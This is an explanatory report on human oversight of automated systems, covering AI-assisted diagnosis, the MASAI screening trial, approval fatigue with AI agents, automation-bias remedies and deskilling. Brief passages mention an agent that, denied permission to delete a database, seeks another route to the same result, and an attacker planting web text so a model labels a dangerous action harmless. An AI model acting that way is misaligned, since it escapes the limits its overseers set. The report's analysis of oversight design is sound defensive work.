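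AI models have improved a lot since 2023. If the pattern still holds, pairs will do worse than the AI alone on more and more tasks, because the AI will more often be the better partner. A person can still improve on a stronger AI's results if the two make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a later study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone. Adding an AI to a group of people improved accuracy, as did adding a person to a group of AIs.

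The two findings are compatible. Combining separate diagnoses lets different errors cancel out, whereas a person who sees the AI's answer first may adopt its error. This supports using AI as a second reader, provided that someone has a good way to resolve disagreements. A hospital also needs enough time and staff to get separate opinions.

The legal paper *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a "MABA-MABA trap", the mistake of adding a person to a flawed machine and expecting the strengths of both. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Those lists describe people and machines each working alone, and correcting a machine may suit neither.

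### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A designer can have a person review only the cases where the machine has low confidence and let the machine handle the rest. Chiodo and colleagues list this design, "active moderation", among the common ones. ITPro's *AWS launches human review service for machine learning models* describes a commercial version that sends low-confidence predictions to human reviewers.

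The earlier break-even example shows when this helps. The operator caught 60% of the machine's errors and made one in 200 of its right answers wrong. Suppose the machine now sends the operator only the 10% of cases in which its confidence is lowest, and these contain 70% of its errors. The table gives the expected number of errors in 100,000 decisions.

| | Machine fails 1% of the time | Machine fails 0.1% of the time |
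|---|---|---|
| No operator | 1,000 | 100 |
| Operator checks every case | 895 | 540 |
| Operator checks the least certain tenth | 627 | 108 |

With the weaker machine, an operator who checks only referred cases does a tenth of the work of one who checks everything, and prevents more than three times as many errors overall. With the better machine, referral avoids nearly all the damage caused by checking everything but is still slightly worse than having no operator.

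The calculation assumes that the operator does as well on uncertain cases as on others, but uncertain cases are probably harder. If the operator changed more than about 4.5% of the machine's right answers on these cases to wrong ones, referral would do more harm than good, even with the weaker machine. But errors are seven times as common among the referred cases as in the whole set, so the operator has more reason to stay alert. The operator could also decide these cases without seeing the machine's answer, which fits Agarwal and colleagues' advice to give each case to either a person or the AI.

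Errors the machine makes with high confidence are the weak point. In the example, 300 of the weaker machine's 1,000 errors never reach a person, so improving the operator's work cannot reduce them. If the machine's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the least certain tenth of cases would contain only a tenth of its errors, and 900 would go through unseen. A designer therefore needs to measure how errors are distributed across confidence levels, and again when the machine or its inputs change.

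Referral also requires unusual skill from the operator. Chiodo and colleagues point out that someone who must correct a result, rather than just stop it, has to be as capable as the machine at the task. Yet an operator who sees only the hardest cases no longer gets the routine practice through which people usually learn the job.

The possible harm of an AI agent's action is often a better reason to involve a person than the agent's uncertainty, because an agent can have high confidence in a destructive action such as deleting a database. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends sorting actions by risk. Agents may read data freely, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. If no reviewer answers in time, the system should normally block the action.

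AWS also wants the final decision on which actions are risky to come from fixed rules, not a language model. An attacker who can plant text in a web page that the agent reads might otherwise get the model to label a dangerous action as harmless. Fixed rules resist this attack, but they can misclassify an action whose danger depends on the circumstances.

### The MASAI trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested using an AI to determine how many radiologists should read each one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to the usual two readings without AI.

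*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, 2026) describes a procedure in which an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists looked at each image without the marks first. The design therefore combined advice on every case with a rule for which cases a second radiologist would read.

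In an early analysis, radiologists found 244 cancers with the AI and 203 without it, or 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 women. The AI did not change how many women they called back. According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), the new procedure cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, and the increase in cancers found was 29% in a later analysis.

Screening that finds more cancers is not necessarily better, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports these results.

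| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand that an increase of less than 20% would count as "non-inferior", and the whole interval is below that limit. The trial is good evidence that the new procedure did not make interval cancers much more common, but it does not establish that they became rarer.

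The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but roughly two-thirds of it came from finding more cancers at screening, and only a third from having fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply about 338 screening cancers and 82 interval cancers with AI, compared with 262 and 93 without it. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

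Some of those extra cancers may have been harmless. In the early analysis, radiologists using AI found 60 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 without AI. Conti notes that this could mean overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient. But the AI also raised sensitivity for invasive cancers, so overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

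The result is still very encouraging for a screening programme short of radiologists. The programme saved almost half of the reading work with no sign of harm, by redirecting people's attention instead of adding another check. But the trial tested the whole procedure at once, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from the marks and how much from the choice between one reader and two.

The trial also does not show that the AI can clear low-risk examinations alone, because a radiologist read every one of them, including those with a score of 1. It does not show how well that radiologist read them, either. There was no second reader who might have caught an oversight, and it is hard to stay vigilant through long runs of healthy images.

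A hospital deciding whether to leave these examinations unread would need to know how many cancers the single reader finds among them. Suppose that 70,000 of 100,000 women get low scores and 40 of them have cancer. A radiologist who finds half of these cancers reads 3,500 mammograms for each cancer found. If the radiologist also calls back 1% of the healthy women in this group, about 700 women have unnecessary further tests. Some programmes might decide that finding 20 cancers justifies the reading time and the extra tests, while others would find more cancers by using the same hours elsewhere.

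Having a person read low-risk examinations has another benefit that these numbers don't measure. If a new X-ray machine caused the AI to give low scores to obvious cancers, the reader might notice within days. Without a reader, the first sign could be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later, unless the hospital kept checking a sample of these examinations.

### The case for removing routine approval

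The strongest recent advocates of removing people from routine checks work in computer security. In June 2026, the technology news site The Next Web reported that Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, compares approvers to nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but gradually stop after weeks of false ones. He says people asked to approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The evidence on approval fatigue in the previous section supports this claim.

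Brandwine would replace step-by-step approval with what he calls "accountability end to end". Each agent would have its own identity, logs would record whom it acted for, and the person who deployed it would answer for any damage. Fixed limits would block destructive actions, and each agent would get only the permissions its task needs. He does not consider these limits foolproof. An agent told to upgrade a database may try to delete and recreate it, and if it lacks permission, it may look for another way to reach the same result.

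Scale is the other part of the argument. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made this point in December 2026 when the company launched Greenlight, a service that checks agents automatically. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports his calculation that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. If errors are independent, the chance is 37%. Requiring no errors at all is a pessimistic measure of success, because agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes.

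Human approval of each step would still leave a substantial chance of error. If approvers caught 13.6% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did with planted dangerous commands, the chance of an error-free run would rise from 37% to 42%. Even a catch rate of 60% would raise it to 67%, and someone would have to read 1,000 prompts.

Greenlight turns a company's written rules into mathematical logic and checks the agent's actions against them. Garman says this proves that an agent cannot break a specified rule. Fatigue does not affect the check, which works the same way on the thousandth action as on the first. But it can enforce only the rules it has, so the proof would still succeed if the company forgot a rule or the software translated one wrongly. An action can also obey every rule and still be wrong for the task, as when an agent pays a permitted amount to the wrong supplier.

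Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells both the agents and the checks. Its advice is more moderate than the headlines suggest. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* puts fixed external limits first, but still recommends that a person make the final decision on high-consequence actions, such as financial transactions or changes to valuable data. It advises companies to record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened, and to give the agent more freedom, one type of operation at a time, when the record justifies it. It also advises them to be ready to withdraw that freedom.

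But AWS itself warns that approval can become reflexive. If it does, the record of what people decided is weak evidence, and a company should base its choice of the operator's role mainly on what happened after those decisions.

According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon has also introduced extra reviews by senior engineers, and its internal documents described a "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. In its security advice, AWS still tells customers to require a person's approval before AI-written code reaches production.

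### The case for keeping people

Rules and automatic limits deal with events that someone foresaw. The main argument for keeping a human operator is that people can also deal with events that no one foresaw. *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) gives the example of the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in Japan. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off all power to several reactors, and the operators could no longer monitor or control the cooling. Their written procedures did not cover this, so they worked out the state of the plant for themselves and used car batteries to power some of its sensors.

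They did not prevent three of the reactors from melting down, so the example shows that people can improvise, but not that improvising is enough. Feary and Roth still think designers too often treat people as the weak link. In most of the 75 fatal airline accidents between 2003 and 2012, no major component failed and the aircraft's systems worked as designed. Those accidents came from combinations of circumstances, which are hard to write rules for in advance.

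People can make such situations worse, too. In 2002, two aircraft approached each other near Lake Constance in Germany. The automatic collision-avoidance system gave one crew an instruction, and an air traffic controller almost immediately gave a different one. The crew followed the controller, and the aircraft collided. Ten years later, studies still found that crews sometimes followed a controller instead of the automatic system, although in some of those situations they were right to.

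Another reason to keep a human operator is to have someone with the authority to stop the machine. A person can decide that the machine should stop without being able to do its job or even knowing what has gone wrong. AWS observes that people pause or ask for help when something seems unusual, while agents may not recognise that anything is unclear. The authority is useful only if the person learns of the problem in time and stopping is safe, which is more often true of a software agent or a parked taxi than of an aircraft.

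Feary and Roth also write that full automation has succeeded in driverless trains and some industrial processes because their designers could describe and control the surroundings. A train on a closed track meets far fewer surprises than a car in a city or an agent with access to the internet.

### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once approving a stream of routine actions is treated as a separate job from handling failures. Brandwine objects to the first job, which the Fukushima operators were not doing. They knew the plant, could reach its equipment and had hours to work. A company can stop asking for routine approvals and still employ people who can investigate, repair and shut down its systems. The remaining disagreements are mostly about facts, and the answers differ from one system to another.

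The choice depends most on how much of the harm a rule could have prevented. A company can count the past incidents and near misses that a rule written beforehand would have stopped. If rules would have stopped nearly all of them, as they might for an agent that only issues refunds up to a fixed amount, the case for removing the approver is strong. If many involved actions that looked permissible and were wrong only in context, automatic limits will let the same kind of harm through again. The count will somewhat overstate how much rules can prevent, because it is easier to think of the right rule after the incident.

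The two sides also make different assumptions about how well people handle unusual events. Advocates of keeping people assume an expert who knows the system well. If Bainbridge is right that skills fade when unused, that expert may no longer exist, and an organisation that will not pay for regular practice should not count on one in its safety case.

A fixed limit usually protects against instant, irreversible damage more dependably than an operator does, while people can review slower or reversible work afterwards. The law may require an operator even where all the other factors favour removing one.

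## Making the operator's check more effective

An organisation that keeps an operator can try to raise the catch rate without raising the wrong-override rate. It can change the information the operator sees, the order in which the operator and the machine answer, or the operator's workload, incentives or skill.

### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation should let the operator follow the machine's reasoning and reject a recommendation that is based on a mistake. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a test of this by Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan. In the test, 572 clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a systematically biased model.

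| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard AI | 75.9% |
| Standard AI with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with explanations | 63.9% |

The biased AI cost the clinicians about 11 percentage points. Explanations recovered about two of them, a difference that chance could explain.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that explanations do so little because people avoid the effort of examining each one and rely instead on a general view of the machine's competence. The mere presence of an explanation can make the machine seem more competent, and people may then accept wrong outputs more often than they would without one.

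Explanations work better when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. An auditor can quickly check an AI that cites the invoice line it used. But if software colours a suspicious patch on an X-ray, the radiologist still has to do the hard part of the task, which is judging the patch.

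Confidence scores have a similar weakness. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, warning people when the AI was unsure made no significant difference. A machine's own confidence score is also least useful when the machine is confidently wrong.

### A warning from a second source

Evidence from outside the machine can expose such errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations.

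The remedy was a nudge that combined a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on a standard test with a rating of each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced the ratings, and physicians saw the average as a number and a coloured traffic light. Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). For comparison, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, though that study used an older version of ChatGPT.

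This result is encouraging for a remedy that requires almost no effort from the physician, but the confidence interval is wide. The trial tested the reminder and the traffic light together, so it does not show which of them worked. The traffic light seems the more likely explanation because it indicated which cases physicians should examine.

If so, much of the benefit came from adding a second automatic check, which helps only to the extent that the other models make different mistakes from the first. Other models can probably detect errors that researchers plant in one model's advice more easily than natural errors, which the models may share. A hospital would need to test the traffic light on natural errors, pay for the extra models, and watch for physicians who stop evaluating the advice whenever the light is green.

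### Setting the alert threshold

Many machines alert the operator only when a score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the machine's misses but increases its false alarms, and too many alerts can wear the operator out.

*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* looked for this effect in 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital, where doctors sometimes used AI that marks possible polyps on the video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

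| Position in the doctor's day | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| First to third procedure | 49.9% | 39.4% |
| Fourth to seventh procedure | 39.9% | 40.9% |

The AI's benefit had disappeared by the fourth procedure. General tiredness is an unlikely explanation, since detection without AI held steady all day. But the study did not vary the number of alerts, so it does not show that fewer alerts would have preserved the benefit.

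Raising the threshold would also make the machine miss more, and operators find it harder to notice a machine's misses than to reject its false alarms, as the mammography experiments showed. Before raising it, a designer could change the form of the alert. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a Norwegian trial of similar software, some doctors found the sound it made especially disturbing but did not object to the box it drew around a polyp.

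### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Cognitive forcing interrupts the operator's quick acceptance of an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing designs online with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, but on a quarter of the questions it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. In the forcing designs, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion, depending on the design.

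| Share who chose the right ingredient to replace | When the AI was wrong | On all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48% and more than tripled the share who were right. But people working without AI did much better on those questions.

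Forcing also made no significant difference over all the questions, which suggests that it made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that people were right in those cases about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. Forcing therefore seems to raise both the catch rate and the wrong-override rate, and it suits tasks where following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

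Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The heart-sound trial found no benefit from judging first either.

An organisation can make better use of the operator's first answer by recording it and sending any disagreement with the machine to another person, as when AI serves as a second reader. The operator then cannot abandon a correct answer unnoticed, but someone has to spend time on every disagreement.

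Forcing has other drawbacks. A 30-second wait on each of 200 prompts would take 100 minutes of a programmer's day. In the meal experiment, the people who did best when the AI's suggestions were wrong tended to like and trust the system least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can overload people and make them perform worse. Operators who dislike a step will probably look for ways around it, so a designer should reserve forcing for the decisions that matter most.

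### Planting errors to keep operators alert

People miss things more often when those things are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a simulated baggage search in which people missed targets four times as often when 1% of the bags contained one as when half did. A good machine makes few errors, so an operator who checks it has the same difficulty.

Seeded errors are outputs known to be wrong, inserted on purpose so that the operator encounters errors more often. Airports have the longest experience with them. Software adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener soon learns that it was a test. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes trials the FAA planned in 1996 in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila to find out whether these planted threats kept baggage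 screeners vigilant. Airports add them to about 1–4% of images, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023).

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the principle with 102 students who searched for a letter T among similar letters. Only one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a T and gave feedback on them, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and their false alarms did not rise significantly.

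The benefit was narrow, however. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the planted displays. Eye-tracking indicated that the planted displays drew attention to things that looked like the planted letter, without making people inspect more of each display. A hospital that plants only obvious tumours may therefore do little to help its radiologists find faint ones.

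Chen and Howe tested planted errors in a simplified simulation of breast screening. In the usual procedure, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the new one, only one person searched each image at first, and the time saved was spent on images with planted targets. This raised the share of images with targets that the person saw from 4% to 44%. With realistic-looking tumours, the new procedure produced more detections and more false alarms, but people were about as good at telling images with tumours from healthy ones as they were under the usual procedure. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

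That comparison was demanding because the planted errors had to outperform a second human reader. Chen and Howe also cite studies of professional baggage screeners and cervical-cancer screeners in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, did improve people's ability to tell targets from harmless images. The effect can fade within a few dozen images, which is a reason to spread the planted errors out.

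These experiments used far more planted errors than airports do. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, the plants raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. The experiments support the principle but do not show that planting threats on 1–4% of images is enough to keep screeners alert.

Planted errors also have to look real. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found visible flaws in about one in six planted images, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. These flaws had a small effect on detection. The paper estimates that if no images were badly aligned, the share of planted threats missed by screeners at the airport studied would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

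Checking planted commands takes an approver little time. Suppose one in every 100 prompts is a plant. A programmer who answers 200 prompts a day then sees two planted commands a day, compared with one truly harmful command every 25 working days, and spends about 20 seconds a day reading the plants. The larger drawbacks are the extra refusals of harmless commands and the work of keeping plants realistic. The system must also block every planted command, even if the programmer approves it, and a hospital must remove planted findings before anyone treats a patient because of them.

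### Shorter shifts, fewer prompts and rewards

The European Union limits baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they rest or move to another task. Buser tested this rule with 71 professional screeners, who inspected images for an hour in a laboratory. Those who took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes detected no more threats than those who worked without breaks, but they reported less distress.

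In a four-month field study, Buser let one group of airport screeners inspect images for up to an hour per session and stop when they felt tired. On average, they stopped after 35 minutes. Their detection of planted threats declined over a session only when they were inspecting many images per minute. Because they could stop early, the study does not show that everyone can safely work for an hour.

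Bainbridge's half-hour limit concerned people watching a source where almost nothing happens. A baggage screener has to decide about every image, which may help maintain attention. For reviewers with similar work, limiting the pace may help more than frequent rotation. Both remedies require more staff, and rotation also adds time for handovers.

Sending operators fewer, more informative prompts reduces their workload without extra staff. The evidence for this approach is indirect. For example, Claude Code users are more willing to reject plans than permission prompts. Actions that no longer trigger a prompt go ahead unreviewed, so a company needs fixed limits on them or a way to undo them.

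Rewards can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people miss fewer rare targets when they are rewarded for finding them. But an operator rewarded only for catching errors has a reason to override the machine too often, so an organisation should count wrong overrides too. It should also remove penalties for overriding, such as extra paperwork.

### Whether working with AI weakens unaided skill

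Operators who work with AI may lose skill, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. Bengio and colleagues cite Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), which compared colonoscopies that 19 doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. Their adenoma detection rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop.

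Since the study was observational, something other than AI could have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists differences between the patients, seasonal changes and longer-term trends as possible explanations. The fall was larger in centres with higher starting rates. This may be because experts have more skill to lose, but unusually high rates also tend to fall back by chance.

Pedersen and colleagues followed up on the question with a trial in Norway, in which 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

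| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unaided procedures, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,753 and 1,521 |
| When the later unaided procedures took place | While doctors used AI in other procedures | After the AI had been removed |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection rate before | 28.4% | 29.7% |
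| Detection rate after | 22.4% | 30.0% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss or gain of skill. Among the experienced ones, the odds of detecting a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A fall as large as the Polish estimate (an odds ratio of 0.69) is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller fall is possible. The AI had not improved these doctors' detection while they were using it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose much skill.

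Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results could be consistent if the loss is temporary and disappears once doctors stop using AI. Even a temporary loss would matter in a hospital that uses AI every day, because if the AI failed, doctors would have to manage without it while their skills were at their weakest.

The inexperienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the final rate was not significantly different from the starting rate. These doctors seem to have benefited from the AI without learning much from it. However, some of them performed very few procedures in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting gain.

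### Keeping skills in practice

Aviation regulators recognised the danger to skills earlier. In 2013, after an increase in handling errors, the FAA encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both training and normal flights. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews the evidence for such practice. In a test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand. Pilots who rely on automation also seem to keep their aircraft-control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, so practice has to include working out what the aircraft is doing.

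The pilot studies are also observational. Encouraging practice does not ensure that it happens, and three years after the FAA's advice, government auditors found that the agency could not easily determine how often pilots flew by hand. Fixed minimums are easier to check. An American airline pilot must make three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type every 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least five 12-hour or seven 8-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. But a pilot could meet the landing requirement without practising the skills needed when automation fails, so an organisation should set minimums for those skills.

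A hospital could similarly have doctors perform some procedures without AI. If its doctors resembled the inexperienced Norwegian group, doing 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies unaided would mean finding polyps in about eight fewer patients. Simulators avoid missing these polyps, but someone has to check that they teach the skills the job requires. Where the task allows a second look, as with mammograms, doctors can judge each image before they see the AI's marks. This gives them regular practice without denying any patient the AI's help, even if it does not make them resist wrong advice.

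Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show why organisations may neglect such practice. As an automatic checker improves, human skill adds less while the checker is working, so maintaining that skill seems less worth paying for. In their example, an organisation with a very good checker detects 99.3% of errors, compared with 86.8% for one with a weaker checker. When the checker first fails, the first organisation detects only 21.5% and the second 75.0%. These figures are illustrative. In the model, an organisation can end up with staff who are unable to take over simply by minimising its expected costs, without anyone being careless.

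Retraining that starts after a failure comes too late for the first errors. If new training takes four months to have an effect and staff lose a tenth of their skill each month, the model implies that they need about 37% more skill than the minimum when the failure begins. As a stopgap, staff could flag work on weaker evidence. In Gan and Gan's example, accepting false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5% raises detection from 21.5% to 50.6%.

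### Which remedies have the best evidence

The table ranks the main remedies by how strong the evidence is that they help operators catch errors.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors with feedback | Several experiments, some with professionals, but few with AI advice | More false alarms |
| Warning from an independent source | One randomised trial with physicians | A second system to run and test |
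| Judging before seeing the answer | Several experiments with mixed results | Time, and more rejection of right answers |
| Regular unaided practice | Observational studies | Lost help from the machine, or simulator time |
| Fewer, more informative prompts | Indirect | Some actions go unreviewed |
| Breaks every 20 minutes | No gain in detection in a laboratory test | More staff |
| Explanations | Little protection unless they make checking easy | Can increase trust in wrong answers |
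| Training or warnings alone | Have not prevented automation bias | Staff time, and a false sense of safety |

Training is probably the most common remedy because an organisation can buy a course without changing the machine, the workload or the deadlines, and can easily record attendance. Making operators aware of a bias also seems like a way to correct it. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to help operators stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that concentrating on this bias alone could encourage operators to reject too many correct outputs.

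Training is rarely enough, because people usually rely on the machine without deciding to. Gan and Gan cite a review which found that neither training nor instructions had prevented automation bias, even in experts. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis which found that measures at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about their biases beforehand. According to ClinicalTrialsFinder, the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had to have at least ten hours of instruction in using language models. A traffic-light signal and a reminder still improved their scores.

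Operators need training in what the machine does and how it fails, as the Lion Air crash showed. But if operators know this and still miss the machine's errors, more time per case or a second source of evidence will probably help more than further training.

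## Testing the operator and the machine together and monitoring them in use

A remedy that raised the catch rate in one experiment may not raise it with a different machine or a busier team. An organisation therefore has to test its own operators with its own machine before relying on them, and keep measuring their joint performance afterwards, because the operators and the machine will both change.

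### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge ten past intensive-care cases each. They describe the experiment in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Participants always saw a display of the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's prediction, as a percentage, of whether the patient would need emergency care, AI annotations marking the relevant data, both, or neither.

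Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

Participants' ratings separated emergencies from other patients 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A 100% loss means the ratings didn't separate the two groups at all. For example, if nurses without AI rated emergencies 4 points higher than other patients on average, a 60% gain would widen the gap to 6.4 points. A 110% loss would change it to −0.4, meaning the nurses were slightly more worried about patients who weren't emergencies.

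Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the marked data did not support the prediction. Rayo thinks the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen.

Misleading predictions from the algorithm led nurses to misjudge some cases that they found easy without it. Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would have suggested that they would work well together, since a designer might have expected the nurses to correct the algorithm's errors on those cases.

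An average can hide this too. Suppose a tool gives the best kind of prediction for 90% of patients, which improves performance by 60%, and the worst kind for the other 10%, which reduces it by 110%. The average improvement is 43%, and a hospital that saw only that figure would probably buy the tool. The average would stay positive until about 35% of predictions were the worst kind.

Most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show whether qualified staff are better at resisting bad predictions. The experiment gives strong evidence that prediction quality can determine whether the operator and machine perform well or badly together, but it doesn't show how often a hospital's own tool would mislead its staff.

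### What a joint test needs

In joint activity testing, a method from Morey and Rayo's laboratory, the tester plots how well the people and the machine perform together against the difficulty of the cases. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* explains that the graph is meant to reveal brittleness, a sudden collapse in performance on hard cases. Suppose one operator and machine get 90%, 80% and 70% of easy, medium and hard cases right, and another pair gets 98%, 92% and 50%. Both pairs average 80%, but the second is the worse choice if the hard cases are the dangerous ones.

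The participants should be people who will do the job, working at the pace and with the interruptions they will have in practice. The test should include cases where the machine is right, slightly wrong and badly wrong. For a programmer who approves a coding agent's commands, a slightly wrong command might change one extra setting, and a badly wrong one might delete a folder. The tester should report results for each type of case separately, alongside results for the operators alone and, where possible, for the machine alone. The nurses did worst with the most misleading predictions, so worse errors are not necessarily easier to catch.

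Few published studies meet all these requirements. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most experiments on overseeing AI as artificial checking tasks that use proxy measures in place of the result that matters. Confidence, for example, is a poor proxy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new interface for checking an AI agent's work. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

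Joint testing is slow and expensive. Most of the Ohio State laboratory's projects have had only 20 to 30 participants. Its researchers hope the graphs will help predict performance on untested cases, but a trend across known difficulties is weak evidence about a new kind of failure. They acknowledge that no test can cover everything, and warn against simply patching each failure a test reveals. They would rather use tests to find designs that help people recognise and recover from unexpected failures.

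### How many errors the operators must see

Only cases where the machine fails provide evidence about the catch rate. If operators miss a share p of the machine's errors, the chance that they catch all of n independent errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1 and n = 29, that is 4.7%. A team that catches all 29 has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 10% of the machine's errors.

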